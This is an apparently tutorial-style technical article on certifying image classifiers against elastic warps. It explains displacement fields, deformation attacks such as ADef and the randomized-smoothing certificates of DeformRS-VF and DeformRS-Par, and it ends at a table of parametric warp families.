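# Certifying image classifiers against elastic warps by smoothing over displacement fields

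## Displacement fields, elastic warps and randomized smoothing

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An elastic warp moves parts of the picture slightly, with neighbouring parts moving almost together, as if the picture were printed on a gently stretched rubber sheet. People usually don't notice a mild warp, but it may change the classifier's answer. Attacks that search for such warps date from 2018. The first proofs that no warp within a given limit changes the classifier's answer on a given picture followed in 2021.

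Researchers call such a proof a certificate. Many certificates come from analysing the network's arithmetic layer by layer, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. Randomized smoothing instead runs the network on many randomly disturbed copies of the picture, takes the most common class as the answer, and derives a guarantee from that class's share of the vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee for random noise on the pixel values. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) moved the randomness to the pixel positions, which is required for a certificate against warps.

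### Images, fields and interpolation

A square digital image $x$ with $W$ pixels on each side is a grid of numbers, where $x(i,j)$ is the brightness at column $i$ and row $j$ (three brightnesses if the image is in colour). CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has colour images with $W = 32$, so each one is a list of 3,072 numbers.

A displacement field $\tau$ assigns to every pixel a shift $\tau(i,j)$ with a horizontal and a vertical component. For a 32 × 32 image that makes 2,048 numbers. The warped image $x^\tau$ takes its value at each pixel from the shifted position in the original:

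$$x^{\tau}(i,j) = x\big((i,j) + \tau(i,j)\big).$$

Each shift points from a pixel in the new image to the place in the old image that its value comes from, so a field that points one pixel to the right everywhere moves the picture one pixel to the left.

Shifted positions mostly fall between grid points, and the value there is usually computed by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. At position $(a,b)$ the grid point $(p,q)$ gets the weight $(1-|p-a|)(1-|q-b|)$. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) gives an example in which the pixel at $(0,0)$ is shifted by $(1.75, -0.5)$. The four surrounding grid points have grey levels 3 at $(1,0)$, 7 at $(2,0)$, 5 at $(1,-1)$ and 9 at $(2,-1)$. Interpolating along the upper row gives $3 + 0.75 \times (7-3) = 6$, and along the lower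 row $5 + 0.75 \times (9-5) = 8$. The position lies halfway between the rows, so the new grey level is 7.

An average of four pixels stays within their range, so a warped image is always a valid image. Averaging does lose some detail. For example, shifting a pattern of alternating black and white columns by half a pixel turns it flat grey. Positions outside the image also need a convention. Simard and colleagues fill them with a background value such as 0, while other work on warps excludes fields that point outside the image.

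### Measuring the size of a field

Researchers usually measure the size of ordinary attacks, which add a small pattern to the pixel values, by the distance between the original and altered images. This distance is a poor measure for warps. If a 32 × 32 greyscale image has a black (0) left half and a white (1) right half, shifting it sideways by one pixel flips a column of 32 pixels between black and white, ignoring the border. The Euclidean distance between the two images is $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$, although hardly anyone could tell them apart. The literature on warps therefore measures the displacement field instead, in three ways that should be kept distinct.

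- The **$\ell_2$ norm of the whole field** is the square root of the sum of all squared shift components, over all pixels. Alfarra and colleagues certify this quantity.
- The **maximum displacement**, written $\|\tau\|_T$, is the length of the longest single shift, $\max_{i,j}\|\tau(i,j)\|_2$. It comes from Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, one of the early attack papers.
- The **flow bound** limits how much neighbours may differ. A field has flow $\gamma$ if, for every pixel and each of its four direct neighbours, neither component of the two shifts differs by more than $\gamma$. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, use it as a hard constraint when they verify networks against smooth fields.

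Four fields on a 32 × 32 image show how little one number determines the others (lengths in pixels, flow at its smallest valid value):

| Field | Maximum displacement | Flow | $\ell_2$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel shifted one step to the right | 1 | 0 | 32 |
| One interior pixel shifted one step, the rest still | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Columns shifted one step left and right in alternation | 1 | 2 | 32 |
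| Rotation by 10° about the centre | 3.8 | 0.17 | 73 |

A translation has flow 0 because all its shifts are equal, and its $\ell_2$ norm is $\sqrt{32 \times 32 \times 1^2} = 32$. The alternating field has the same maximum displacement and $\ell_2$ norm but breaks up the image, and of the three measures only flow distinguishes the two fields.

In general $\|\tau\|_T \le \|\tau\|_2 \le W\,\|\tau\|_T$, so the size of the displacement that an $\ell_2$ certificate covers depends on the shape of the field. A guarantee for all fields with $\ell_2$ norm up to $R$ pixels covers a shift of a single pixel by $R$, but a translation of a whole 32 × 32 image only by $R/32$. The certified radius also depends on the units. Alfarra and colleagues rescale coordinates so that every image side runs from −1 to 1, which makes one pixel about 0.06 on a 32-pixel side and about 0.009 on a 224-pixel side. In those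 units, translating the whole image by one pixel gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 2 at either resolution.

Alaifari and colleagues point out that none of the three is a distance between images, because different fields can yield the same warped image. For example, every field leaves a blank image unchanged.

### What makes a warp elastic, and when it folds

A warp is elastic when its shifts vary smoothly from pixel to pixel without amounting to a rotation, translation or scaling of the whole image. Elastic warps entered machine learning as a way of making more training data. Simard and colleagues used them to enlarge MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, because they thought handwriting varies through small uncontrolled movements of the hand muscles, which inertia dampens. Their method draws a random number between −1 and 1 for each component of each pixel's shift, blurs the two resulting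 grids with a Gaussian of width $\sigma$, and multiplies them by a strength $\alpha$. With a tiny $\sigma$, neighboring pixels move in unrelated directions and the digit breaks up. An intermediate $\sigma$ gives an elastic warp. A large $\sigma$ gives a warp close to an affine map (a mix of rotation, scaling, shearing and translation), and a very large one gives a plain translation.

The best values for their 29 × 29 images were $\sigma = 4$ and $\alpha = 34$, although a figure caption in the same paper describes $\sigma = 4$ as too variable and $\sigma = 8$ as realistic for handwriting. A small convolutional network misclassified 0.6% of the test digits when trained on affine distortions and 0.4% when trained on elastic ones, which Simard and colleagues believed to be the best result on MNIST at the time. That is a difference of 20 errors on 10,000 digits, so the advantage of elastic distortions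 is more convincing for their plain two-layer network, where error fell from 1.6% without distortions to 1.1% with affine and 0.7% with elastic ones.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Robust Semantic Segmentation Performance via Label-only Elastic Deformations*, still generate displacement fields by drawing uniform noise, blurring it and scaling it, and they report better segmentation (labelling every pixel of a photograph) on several benchmarks. But they warp only the labels, not the photographs, because they argue that naive warping adds unrealistic texture to colour images. This may also be a problem for any method that has to train a classifier on heavily warped photographs.

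A displacement field that varies too abruptly can fold the image, meaning that neighbouring pixels change order. For example, if grid points lie at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and only the point at 1 moves, by 1.5 steps to 2.5, it passes its neighbour at 2. As the grid position rises from 1 to 2, the position from which the warp reads falls from 2.5 to 2, so a strip of the picture appears in reverse. In two dimensions, the Jacobian determinant, the signed factor by which the warp locally scales area, is negative where the image folds.

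People who align medical scans try to avoid folds because a folded map has no inverse, and they usually check for them by estimating the determinant at the grid points. Zhao, Zhou and Liao (2026), in *Certified Folding-Free Deformable Image Registration*, use a two-dimensional version of the 1.5-step example to show how this check fails. The standard estimate at a point compares its two neighbours and ignores the point itself. In the row of four it gives $(2-0)/2 = 1$ at the moved point and $(3-2.5)/2 = 0.25$ at the point it overtook. Both are positive, so the check misses the fold. When Zhao and colleagues applied an exact test to the output of ANTs SyN, an established alignment method, they found that every map had cells with a non-positive determinant that the grid-point check had missed, typically around ten per map.

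A flow bound $\gamma < 1/2$ excludes folds. Inside each grid cell, every entry of the Jacobian matrix then differs from the corresponding entry of the identity matrix by at most $\gamma$, so the determinant is at least $(1-\gamma)^2 - \gamma^2 = 1 - 2\gamma > 0$. A limit on the maximum displacement permits folds once it exceeds half a pixel, since two neighbouring pixels can then pass each other. A limit on the $\ell_2$ norm is even weaker, because the four-point example has an $\ell_2$ norm of only 1.5 in an image of any size.

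### Attacks by deformation

ADef, the attack by Alaifari and colleagues, looks for a small field that changes the answer. Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for some wrong class minus its score for the correct one; $f$ is negative as long as the classifier is right. Let $D$ be the derivative of this difference with respect to the shifts, one two-component vector per pixel. To first order, the field of smallest $\ell_2$ norm that brings the difference to zero is

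$$\tau = -\frac{f(x)}{\sum_{i,j}\|D(i,j)\|_2^2}\,D.$$

The algorithm smooths this field with a Gaussian filter, rescales it so that it still solves the equation, warps the image and repeats until the predicted class changes. The shifts concentrate on edges, because moving a pixel within a flat region changes nothing. Alaifari and colleagues tested it on Inception-v3, a network that classifies photographs from the standard ImageNet benchmark into 1,000 classes. They counted an attack as successful only if no pixel moved by more than three pixel widths. ADef succeeded on 98.94% of the images that the network had classified correctly, and the largest displacement in each image averaged 0.60 pixel widths. The largest change in a pixel value averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 26 times the limit of 2/255 common for pixel attacks on ImageNet.

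*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that favours smooth warps but sets no hard limit on how far a pixel may travel. The attack minimises the sum of two terms. The first falls as the network moves towards a chosen wrong class, and the second, a flow penalty, adds up the differences between the shifts of adjacent pixels. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached the chosen class for 99.56% of images against a 32-layer residual network. Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 online workers pairs of original and warped photographs, each pair for two seconds, and asked which photograph was more realistic. The workers picked the warped one 47% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

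Adversarial training, the practice of training a network on attacked images, gave mixed protection. Xiao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against pixel perturbations and found that a strong pixel attack still succeeded on 21.4% of images, while their warps succeeded on 49.2%. On MNIST, Alaifari and colleagues found that training against pixel perturbations cut ADef's success rate to 6.7% on one network and 20.4% on another. Training on ADef's own warps left the rates at 54.2% and 45.1%. These rates depend on the attack as much as on the network, and they describe convolutional networks from the 2010s. A low success rate for one attack does not guarantee a low rate for the next, which is the main reason for wanting certificates.

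*AutoFFS* (Friedrich, Bieder and colleagues, 2026) applies smooth adversarial deformation outside security, to plan facial feminization surgery. The method trains classifiers to distinguish male from female skulls in medical scans, then optimises a smooth deformation, controlled by a 32 × 32 × 32 lattice of points, until the classifiers label a given skull female. Two classifiers not used in the optimisation changed their predictions for every test skull. This rate dropped to about 71% when the optimisation used a single classifier instead of an ensemble of six. Human observers also perceived the intended sex in the deformed skulls. The warp therefore changes the correct label, so a classifier certified to keep its original prediction under that warp would be wrong. Certificates against warps make sense only for warps small enough to preserve the correct label.

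### Randomized smoothing with pixel noise

Cohen and colleagues start from any base classifier $f$, normally an ordinary trained network, and define the smoothed classifier $g$ as the class that $f$ returns most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ hits every pixel value independently:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

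Suppose that under this noise $f$ returns class $A$ with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B \le p_A$. Then $g$ returns $A$ for every image $x + \delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2 < R$, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function ($\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$). This $R$ is the certified radius.

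The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Moving from $x$ to $x+\delta$ moves the centre of the noise cloud. We know only that $f$ returns $A$ on at least a share $p_A$ of the old cloud, so we look for the classifier with that property that is least likely to return $A$ on the new cloud. By an argument in the style of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on optimal statistical tests, this classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$ and returns $A$ on the side away from the shift. It returns $A$ on the new cloud with probability $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$. This probability exceeds one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, and with two classes $R$ reduces to this bound. Since the flat-boundary classifier is a possible $f$, no method can certify a larger radius from the probabilities alone.

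The argument does not depend on any property of $f$, such as its architecture, smoothness or size. It therefore works for large networks, and also when $f$ includes a further processing step such as a warp.

What stands between the theorem and practice is that nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run 100 noisy copies of the image through $f$ and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
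2. Run 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get the candidate class. (Reusing the first batch would bias the count upwards.)
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on $p_A$ that fails with probability at most 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, set $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and return the class with radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Otherwise abstain.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the confidence bound is about 0.989 and the radius is about $2.29\,\sigma$, or 0.57 at $\sigma = 0.25$. For each image, there is a chance of at most one in a thousand that the returned radius is wrong.

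The number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. If all 100,000 copies get the same class, the best available lower bound on $p_A$ is $0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99993) \approx 3.8$. No image can therefore get a radius above about 3.8 times the noise level $\sigma$, even if $f$ returns the same class everywhere. Raising this limit even slightly takes many more samples. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a radius of $4\sigma$ needs roughly $10^5$ samples, but their formula gives about 218,000, and about 24 million for $5\sigma$. With the standard 100,000 samples, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti. Prediction without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 samples, but the procedure then abstained on 12% of images.

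A bigger radius therefore needs a bigger $\sigma$, but more noise lowers accuracy. Clean accuracy, the share of ImageNet test images that the smoothed classifier got right without any attack, was 67% at $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. Certified accuracy, the share both classified correctly and certified up to a given radius, was 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0, using the best noise level tried for each radius.

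These radii are far too small for warps. If the earlier half-black, half-white picture is in colour and has the 224 × 224 size common for ImageNet, a one-pixel shift changes 224 pixels in three colour channels, a distance of $\sqrt{672} \approx 26$. Because the certified radius is at most 3.8 times the noise level, certifying this invisible shift would need a noise level of at least 6.8, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. The alternative is to add the noise to the displacement field and let the base classifier vote over randomly warped copies of the picture.

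## Random displacement of every pixel

Alfarra and colleagues call their method DeformRS-VF, where VF stands for vector field. It warps many copies of an image, each with a fresh random displacement field that moves every pixel independently, and runs the base classifier on each copy. The winning class's share of the vote gives a radius, and no displacement field with a norm below that radius can change the prediction.

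### Averaging over the sampling grid

Let $p$ be the grid of undisturbed pixel positions, and let $I(x,q)$ be the image that results from reading $x$ at the positions $q$, with interpolation between grid points. The warped image from the previous section is then $x^\tau = I(x, p+\tau)$. For each class $c$ the base classifier returns a score $f_c$ between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. The smoothed classifier averages these scores over random fields $\varepsilon$:

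$$\hat g_c(x,p) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[f_c\big(I(x,\,p+\varepsilon)\big)\big].$$

The field $\varepsilon$ has two independent random components per pixel, or 1,568 for an MNIST digit and 2,048 for a CIFAR-10 image. The components are either Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ or uniform between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. If $f_c$ is 1 for the class the base classifier picks and 0 for the others, then $\hat g_c$ is the probability that the classifier assigns class $c$ to a randomly warped copy of the image.

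This method differs from that of Cohen and colleagues only in where the noise enters. They average $f(x+\varepsilon)$, which adds a random number to every pixel's brightness, so a blank wall becomes as grainy as a face does. Noise on the positions changes a pixel only if nearby pixels have a different brightness, so a blank wall stays blank while edges become ragged. Every brightness in the noisy copy is an average of brightnesses in the original.

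An attacker in this setting adds a field $\tau$ of their own to the grid, and the smoothed classifier then computes $\hat g_c(x, p+\tau)$, the average of $f_c(I(x, p+\tau+\varepsilon))$. It reads the original picture once, at positions that combine the attacker's shifts with the random ones. (An image that somebody has already warped goes through interpolation twice, which is a different situation and needs its own analysis.)

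Alfarra and colleagues let each side of the image run from −1 to 1, so one unit is 14 pixels on a 28-pixel MNIST digit, 16 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image and 112 pixels on a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph. The lowest noise level in their MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, $\sigma = 0.1$, therefore moves each pixel by separate random amounts horizontally and vertically, each with a standard deviation of 1.4 pixels on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the same noise level would give a standard deviation of 11.2 pixels.

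### Theorem 1 and its proof

Let $A$ be the class with the highest average score, $p_A$ that score, and $p_B$ the highest average score of any other class. Theorem 1 of Alfarra and colleagues guarantees that $A$ remains the answer on the grid $p+\tau$ as long as

$$\|\tau\|_2 < \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big) \quad\text{for Gaussian noise,}$$

$$\|\tau\|_1 < \lambda\,(p_A-p_B) \quad\text{for uniform noise.}$$

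The $\ell_1$ norm $\|\tau\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all shift components. The Gaussian formula is the one Cohen and colleagues proved for pixel noise, but here the radius bounds the size of a displacement field.

The proof rests on a bound on how fast the average scores can change. A function $h$ is $L$-Lipschitz in some norm if $|h(\tau)-h(\tau')| \le L\,\|\tau-\tau'\|$ for all $\tau$ and $\tau'$, which means that its slope never exceeds $L$. Suppose that every class has a score $h_c(\tau)$ that is $L$-Lipschitz in the attacker's field. A field $\tau$ can lower the score of class $A$ by at most $L\|\tau\|$ and raise the score of a rival by at most $L\|\tau\|$. Class $A$ therefore stays ahead of every rival as long as $2L\|\tau\|$ is smaller than the lead it had at the start, and the certified radius is

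$$R = \frac{h_A(0)-h_B(0)}{2L}.$$

The remaining step is to find $L$ for each kind of noise. For a fixed image $x$, let $F_c(\tau) = f_c(I(x,p+\tau))$ be the base classifier's score as a function of the displacement field, and let $G_c(\tau) = \mathbb{E}[F_c(\tau+\varepsilon)]$ be its average over the noise.

With uniform noise, the random fields fill a cube with sides of length $2\lambda$ centred on $\tau$. If the attacker changes one shift component by $t$, the cube slides by $t$ along one axis, which replaces a fraction $t/(2\lambda)$ of its volume. Because $F_c$ lies between 0 and 1, its average over the cube changes by at most $t/(2\lambda)$. These bounds add up when several components change, so $G_c$ is $1/(2\lambda)$-Lipschitz in the $\ell_1$ norm. Putting $L = 1/(2\lambda)$ into the formula for $R$ gives $\lambda(p_A-p_B)$.

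With Gaussian noise, the Lipschitz function is $\Phi^{-1}(G_c)$, a stretched version of the average score. The argument comes from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), which uses it to derive the pixel-noise certificate a second way. Take any direction $u$ of length 1 in the space of fields, and let $s$ be the noise component along $u$ divided by $\sigma$, which is a standard Gaussian number. Moving the centre of the noise cloud along $u$ changes the average at the rate

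$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F_c\, s\big].$$

$F_c$ lies between 0 and 1 and has average $P = G_c$. Under these constraints, the expectation is largest when $F_c$ equals 1 for $s$ above $-\Phi^{-1}(P)$ and 0 below it, since this threshold makes the average equal $P$. Any other function with the same average has some of its weight below the threshold, and moving that weight above it would increase the expectation. The maximum is $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(P))$, where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density, so the slope of $G_c$ is at most $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(G_c))/\sigma$.

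By the chain rule, the slope of $\Phi^{-1}(G_c)$ is the slope of $G_c$ divided by $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(G_c))$. The density cancels, which leaves a slope of at most $1/\sigma$ in every direction. Putting $L = 1/\sigma$ into the formula for $R$ gives the Gaussian radius.

Without the stretching by $\Phi^{-1}$, the slope of $G_c$ is at most $\varphi(0)/\sigma \approx 0.4/\sigma$. Since the lead $p_A - p_B$ can't exceed 1, no certified radius could exceed about $1.25\,\sigma$. With the stretching, a class that wins 99% of the vote gets a radius of more than $2\sigma$.

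### Why the picture and the interpolation rule drop out

The proof requires only that the values of $F_c$ lie between 0 and 1. $F_c$ includes the image, the interpolation rule and the network, so these affect the radius only through the vote. The proof would also hold with bicubic interpolation, which averages sixteen neighbouring pixels, or with copying the nearest pixel, instead of bilinear interpolation. Displacements may point outside the image as long as the rule gives those positions some value. The theorem also covers fields that fold the image.

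The guarantee covers only warps that resample the original image with the same interpolation rule used for certification. Certifying with bilinear interpolation, for example, gives no guarantee against an attacker whose warp uses a different rule.

The certified radius can also be smaller than the true safe radius because the certificate ignores the picture. The radius of Cohen and colleagues is the best possible because it is exact for a classifier with a flat boundary, which reacts to the noise in every coordinate that the attacker uses. A classifier that sees only the warped picture can't always do this. For instance, small shifts of a pixel deep inside a black background don't change the picture, but they still count towards the norm.

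### From vote counts to pixels

Suppose an MNIST digit goes through the procedure at $\sigma = 0.1$. Alfarra and colleagues use the public code of Cohen and colleagues with the same settings, so the vote is over 100,000 warped copies. Say 97,000 of them get the label "7".

1. The lower confidence bound on the true share is 0.9683, a little below the observed 0.97.
2. With all other votes given to one rival ($p_B = 0.0317$), the radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.9683) = 0.1 \times 1.856 = 0.186$ in normalised units.
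3. One unit is 14 pixels, so the radius is 2.6 pixels.

The smoothed classifier will thus answer "7" for every field whose squared shift components add up to less than $2.6^2 \approx 6.8$.

Uniform noise with the same standard deviation has $\lambda = 0.1 \times \sqrt{3}$, or 2.4 pixels. With the same vote count it gives an $\ell_1$ radius of $2.4 \times (0.9683 - 0.0317) \approx 2.3$ pixels. This guarantee is far weaker than the similar number suggests, because the $\ell_1$ norm adds up absolute values and so grows much faster than the $\ell_2$ norm when many pixels move. Moving a whole digit sideways by a tenth of a pixel gives a displacement field with an $\ell_2$ norm of 2.8 and an $\ell_1$ norm of 78. The uniform radius also cannot exceed $\lambda$, because $p_A - p_B$ is at most 1. Alfarra and colleagues used Gaussian noise for arbitrary fields, because the shifts can take any value,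 and kept uniform noise for bounded quantities such as a rotation angle.

### Training and results

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier recognises jittered pictures. An ordinary network usually doesn't, because jittered pictures are unlike those in its training set. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the random field on an MNIST digit has an $\ell_2$ norm of about $1.4 \times \sqrt{1568} \approx 55$ pixels, about twenty times the radius in the example above. Cohen and colleagues describe the same imbalance for pixel noise and interpret it as large random disturbances drowning out small adversarial ones.

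To remedy this, Alfarra and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network for 90 epochs (passes through the training set) on images warped by the same kind of random field they used for certification. Training and certifying on MNIST and CIFAR-10 each used a single NVIDIA 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card.

On MNIST, about 90% of the test digits were classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 2 pixels. Alfarra and colleagues report 60% at the same radius on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is harder even without noise, so the gap can't be attributed to warping alone. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a digit needs roughly 92,600 of the 100,000 votes to reach a radius of 2 pixels. A CIFAR-10 photograph needs fewer, about 89,700, because the same normalised noise is larger in pixels there.

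Certifying one image takes about 100,000 passes through the network, so certifying the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 takes about a billion. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for the same number of samples with a 110-layer network. DeformRS-VF adds only an interpolation step to each pass, which takes little compute for a small image compared with running the network.

### What a radius of 2 pixels contains

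The radius of 2 pixels in the headline result is a budget for the whole field. If $k$ pixels all move by a distance $d$, the $\ell_2$ norm is $d\sqrt{k}$, so a few pixels can move far or many pixels can move a little. Some of the largest fields that fit into the budget on a 28 × 28 digit are these (shifts and flow in pixels):

| Field | Longest single shift | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel moves, the rest stay still | 2 | 2 |
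| A 2 × 2 patch moves sideways | 1 | 1 |
| A 4 × 4 patch moves sideways | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A 5 × 5 patch rotates by 11.5° about its centre | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| A smooth bulge that fades out over a few pixels | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| The whole image moves sideways | 0.07 | 0 |

In the bulge, all shifts point the same way and shrink with the distance $r$ from the centre as $e^{-r^2/8}$. It is the closest thing in the table to an elastic warp, and its flow is well below 1/2, the value at which folds become possible. Alfarra and colleagues give fields confined to a patch as their examples of what their theorem covers beyond global transformations.

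The guarantee is weak for translations, as the last row shows. It covers a shift of only 0.07 pixels, far too small for a person to notice, while a shift of two pixels has a norm of 56. MNIST's black background helps a little, because moving only the pixels on and next to the pen stroke gives the same shifted digit. If there are 200 such pixels, the budget allows a shift of 0.14 pixels, which is still invisible.

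Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that DeformRS-VF certifies only imperceptible deformations, which they attribute to the number of dimensions, two per pixel. They defend such certificates by noting that real attacks can be imperceptible too. The argument has some force because ADef searches for a displacement field with a small $\ell_2$ norm, the same quantity that the theorem bounds. But the certificates don't protect against an attacker who uses a mild but visible stretch of the whole picture, which moves hundreds of pixels at once and so exceeds the certified $\ell_2$ radius almost immediately.

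### Jitter and elastic warps

Kim and colleagues describe elastic deformation as smooth, non-rigid change that preserves the image's continuity and structure. The random fields in DeformRS-VF are not elastic warps, because they shift each pixel independently and so preserve neither. With noise of standard deviation 1.4 pixels, the difference between the horizontal shifts of two adjacent pixels has a standard deviation of $1.4 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2$ pixels. Two horizontal neighbours change order when this difference falls below −1 pixel, which happens for about 31% of such pairs. Flow, as Ruoss and colleagues define it, is around 7 pixels for a typical random field on a digit.

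The recipe of Simard and colleagues, which *Semi-Supervised Segmentation of Mitochondria from Electron Microscopy Images Using Spatial Continuity* (2022) applies to microscope images, also starts with independent shifts but then blurs them. Blurring averages positive and negative shifts to nearly zero, so the recipe then multiplies them by a large factor. With the settings that Simard and colleagues preferred for digits (a blur of width 4 and a factor of 34), the shifts have a standard deviation of about 1.4 pixels if the blurring weights add up to 1, the same as the jitter on MNIST at $\sigma = 0.1$. However, the difference between neighbouring pixels' shifts has a standard deviation of only 0.24 pixels, and about one pair in 50,000 changes order.

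The roughness of the noise doesn't restrict which attacks the certificate covers. The attacker's field shifts the centre of the noise distribution, and the proof bounds the change in the vote for a shift in any direction. The same guarantee therefore applies to smooth and rough fields with a norm of 1.9 pixels. Rough noise does reduce accuracy, because the network must recognise pictures with scrambled detail even if the expected attacks are all smooth. The guarantee also covers many rough fields that an elastic attacker would never use.

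Blurring the noise before adding it to the grid would shift protection towards smooth fields. *ANCER* (2021), a paper on pixel noise whose strength differs from one direction to another, proves the Lipschitz result for Gaussian noise with any positive definite covariance matrix $\Sigma$. As the proof above treats the field like any other input, the result carries over, and the certificate becomes

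$$\sqrt{\tau^\top \Sigma^{-1}\tau} < \tfrac12\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

This describes an ellipsoid, which is long in the directions where the noise varies a lot. Suppose Gaussian noise is blurred with width 4, wrapping around at the image border, and scaled to 1.4 pixels per component. It then varies about 14 times as much in the direction of a whole-image translation as independent jitter does. With the 97,000 votes of the earlier example, the certificate would cover translations of up to 1.3 pixels, compared with 0.09 for independent jitter. But the ellipsoid is almost flat in the direction of rough fields, so even a tiny shift of a single pixel would fall outside it. For efficiency, *ANCER* uses only diagonal matrices, which allow the noise strength to differ between coordinates but not the noise to be correlated, and Alfarra and colleagues use independent noise throughout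 their vector-field experiments. It is therefore an open question how many votes a real classifier would get under blurred noise, although smooth warps ought to be easier to recognise than jitter.

The shifts can also be too correlated. If every pixel gets the same random shift, all the noisy copies are translations, and smoothing no longer gives a certificate against arbitrary fields. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) illustrates the problem with two-pixel images and uniform noise on the brightnesses. When both pixels get the same random number, the noisy copies of an image lie on a line. The copies of a slightly different image generally lie on a parallel line, so the two sets don't overlap, and votes on one give no information about the other. In the same way, votes on translated copies of a photograph give no information about copies in which one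 pixel has also moved on its own. This noise can protect only against an attacker who is also limited to translations.

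## Random values of a few warp parameters

DeformRS-VF covers 1,568 independent shift components on an MNIST digit, and even a tiny movement of the whole digit reaches the limit of what it can certify. Many warps have far fewer parameters, such as two for a translation and one for a rotation. DeformRS-Par, the second method of Alfarra and colleagues, adds random noise to these parameters and generates the displacement field from the result.

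### Corollary 1

Let $\phi$ be a list of $d$ parameters and $v_\phi$ the displacement field they generate on the pixel grid $p$. The smoothed classifier is

$$\tilde g_\phi(x,p) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[f\big(I(x,\,p+v_{\phi+\varepsilon})\big)\big],$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ now has only $d$ components. For each vote, the procedure draws $\varepsilon$, adds it to $\phi$, generates the field, warps the original picture and runs the base classifier on the copy. If $\phi$ is a rotation angle, every copy is a cleanly rotated picture. For an untouched picture, $\phi$ has the values that change nothing, such as an angle of 0 or a scaling factor of 1.

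Corollary 1 gives the same radii as Theorem 1, but they apply to changes in the parameters. If class $A$ wins at $\phi$, it also wins at $\phi+\xi$ when $\|\xi\|_2$ is below the Gaussian radius or, with uniform noise, when $\|\xi\|_1$ is below $\lambda\,(p_A-p_B)$.

The earlier proof carries over because it requires only that the values of $F_c$ lie between 0 and 1. This still holds for $F_c(\phi) = f_c(I(x,p+v_\phi))$, which takes $d$ numbers as input instead of two per pixel. The field can depend on $\phi$ in any way, including nonlinearly, as it does for rotations.

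The argument requires that the attacker's change $\xi$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ add up in the parameter list before the field is generated. This holds for an attacker who controls the parameters, such as the pose of a face in a simulator, but may not hold for one who submits an already warped picture.

In the earlier MNIST example, 97,000 of 100,000 votes at $\sigma = 0.1$ gave a radius of 2.6 pixels. Under DeformRS-VF, this radius covers a translation of the whole digit by only $2.6/28 \approx 0.09$ pixels. If the noise is instead added to the two translation parameters and the vote is the same, the radius covers a translation of 2.6 pixels, but the guarantee then covers only translations.

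### Translation, rotation, scaling and affine maps

In Alfarra and colleagues' formulas, $n$ is a pixel's horizontal position and $m$ is its vertical position. Both run from −1 to 1 and are 0 at the centre of the image.

| Family | Parameters | Horizontal shift | Vertical shift | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | $t_u, t_v$ | $t_u$ | $t_v$ | Gaussian |
| Rotation | $\theta$ | $n(\cos\theta-1) - m\sin\theta$ | $n\sin\theta + m(\cos\theta-1)$ | uniform |
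| Scaling | $\alpha$ | $(\alpha-1)\,n$ | $(\alpha-1)\,m$ | uniform |
| Affine | $a,b,c,d,e,f$ | $an+bm+e$ | $cn+dm+f$ | Gaussian |

Each shift gives the position where a pixel reads its value, so scaling by $\alpha = 1.2$ makes each pixel read from a position 20% further out, which shrinks the picture.

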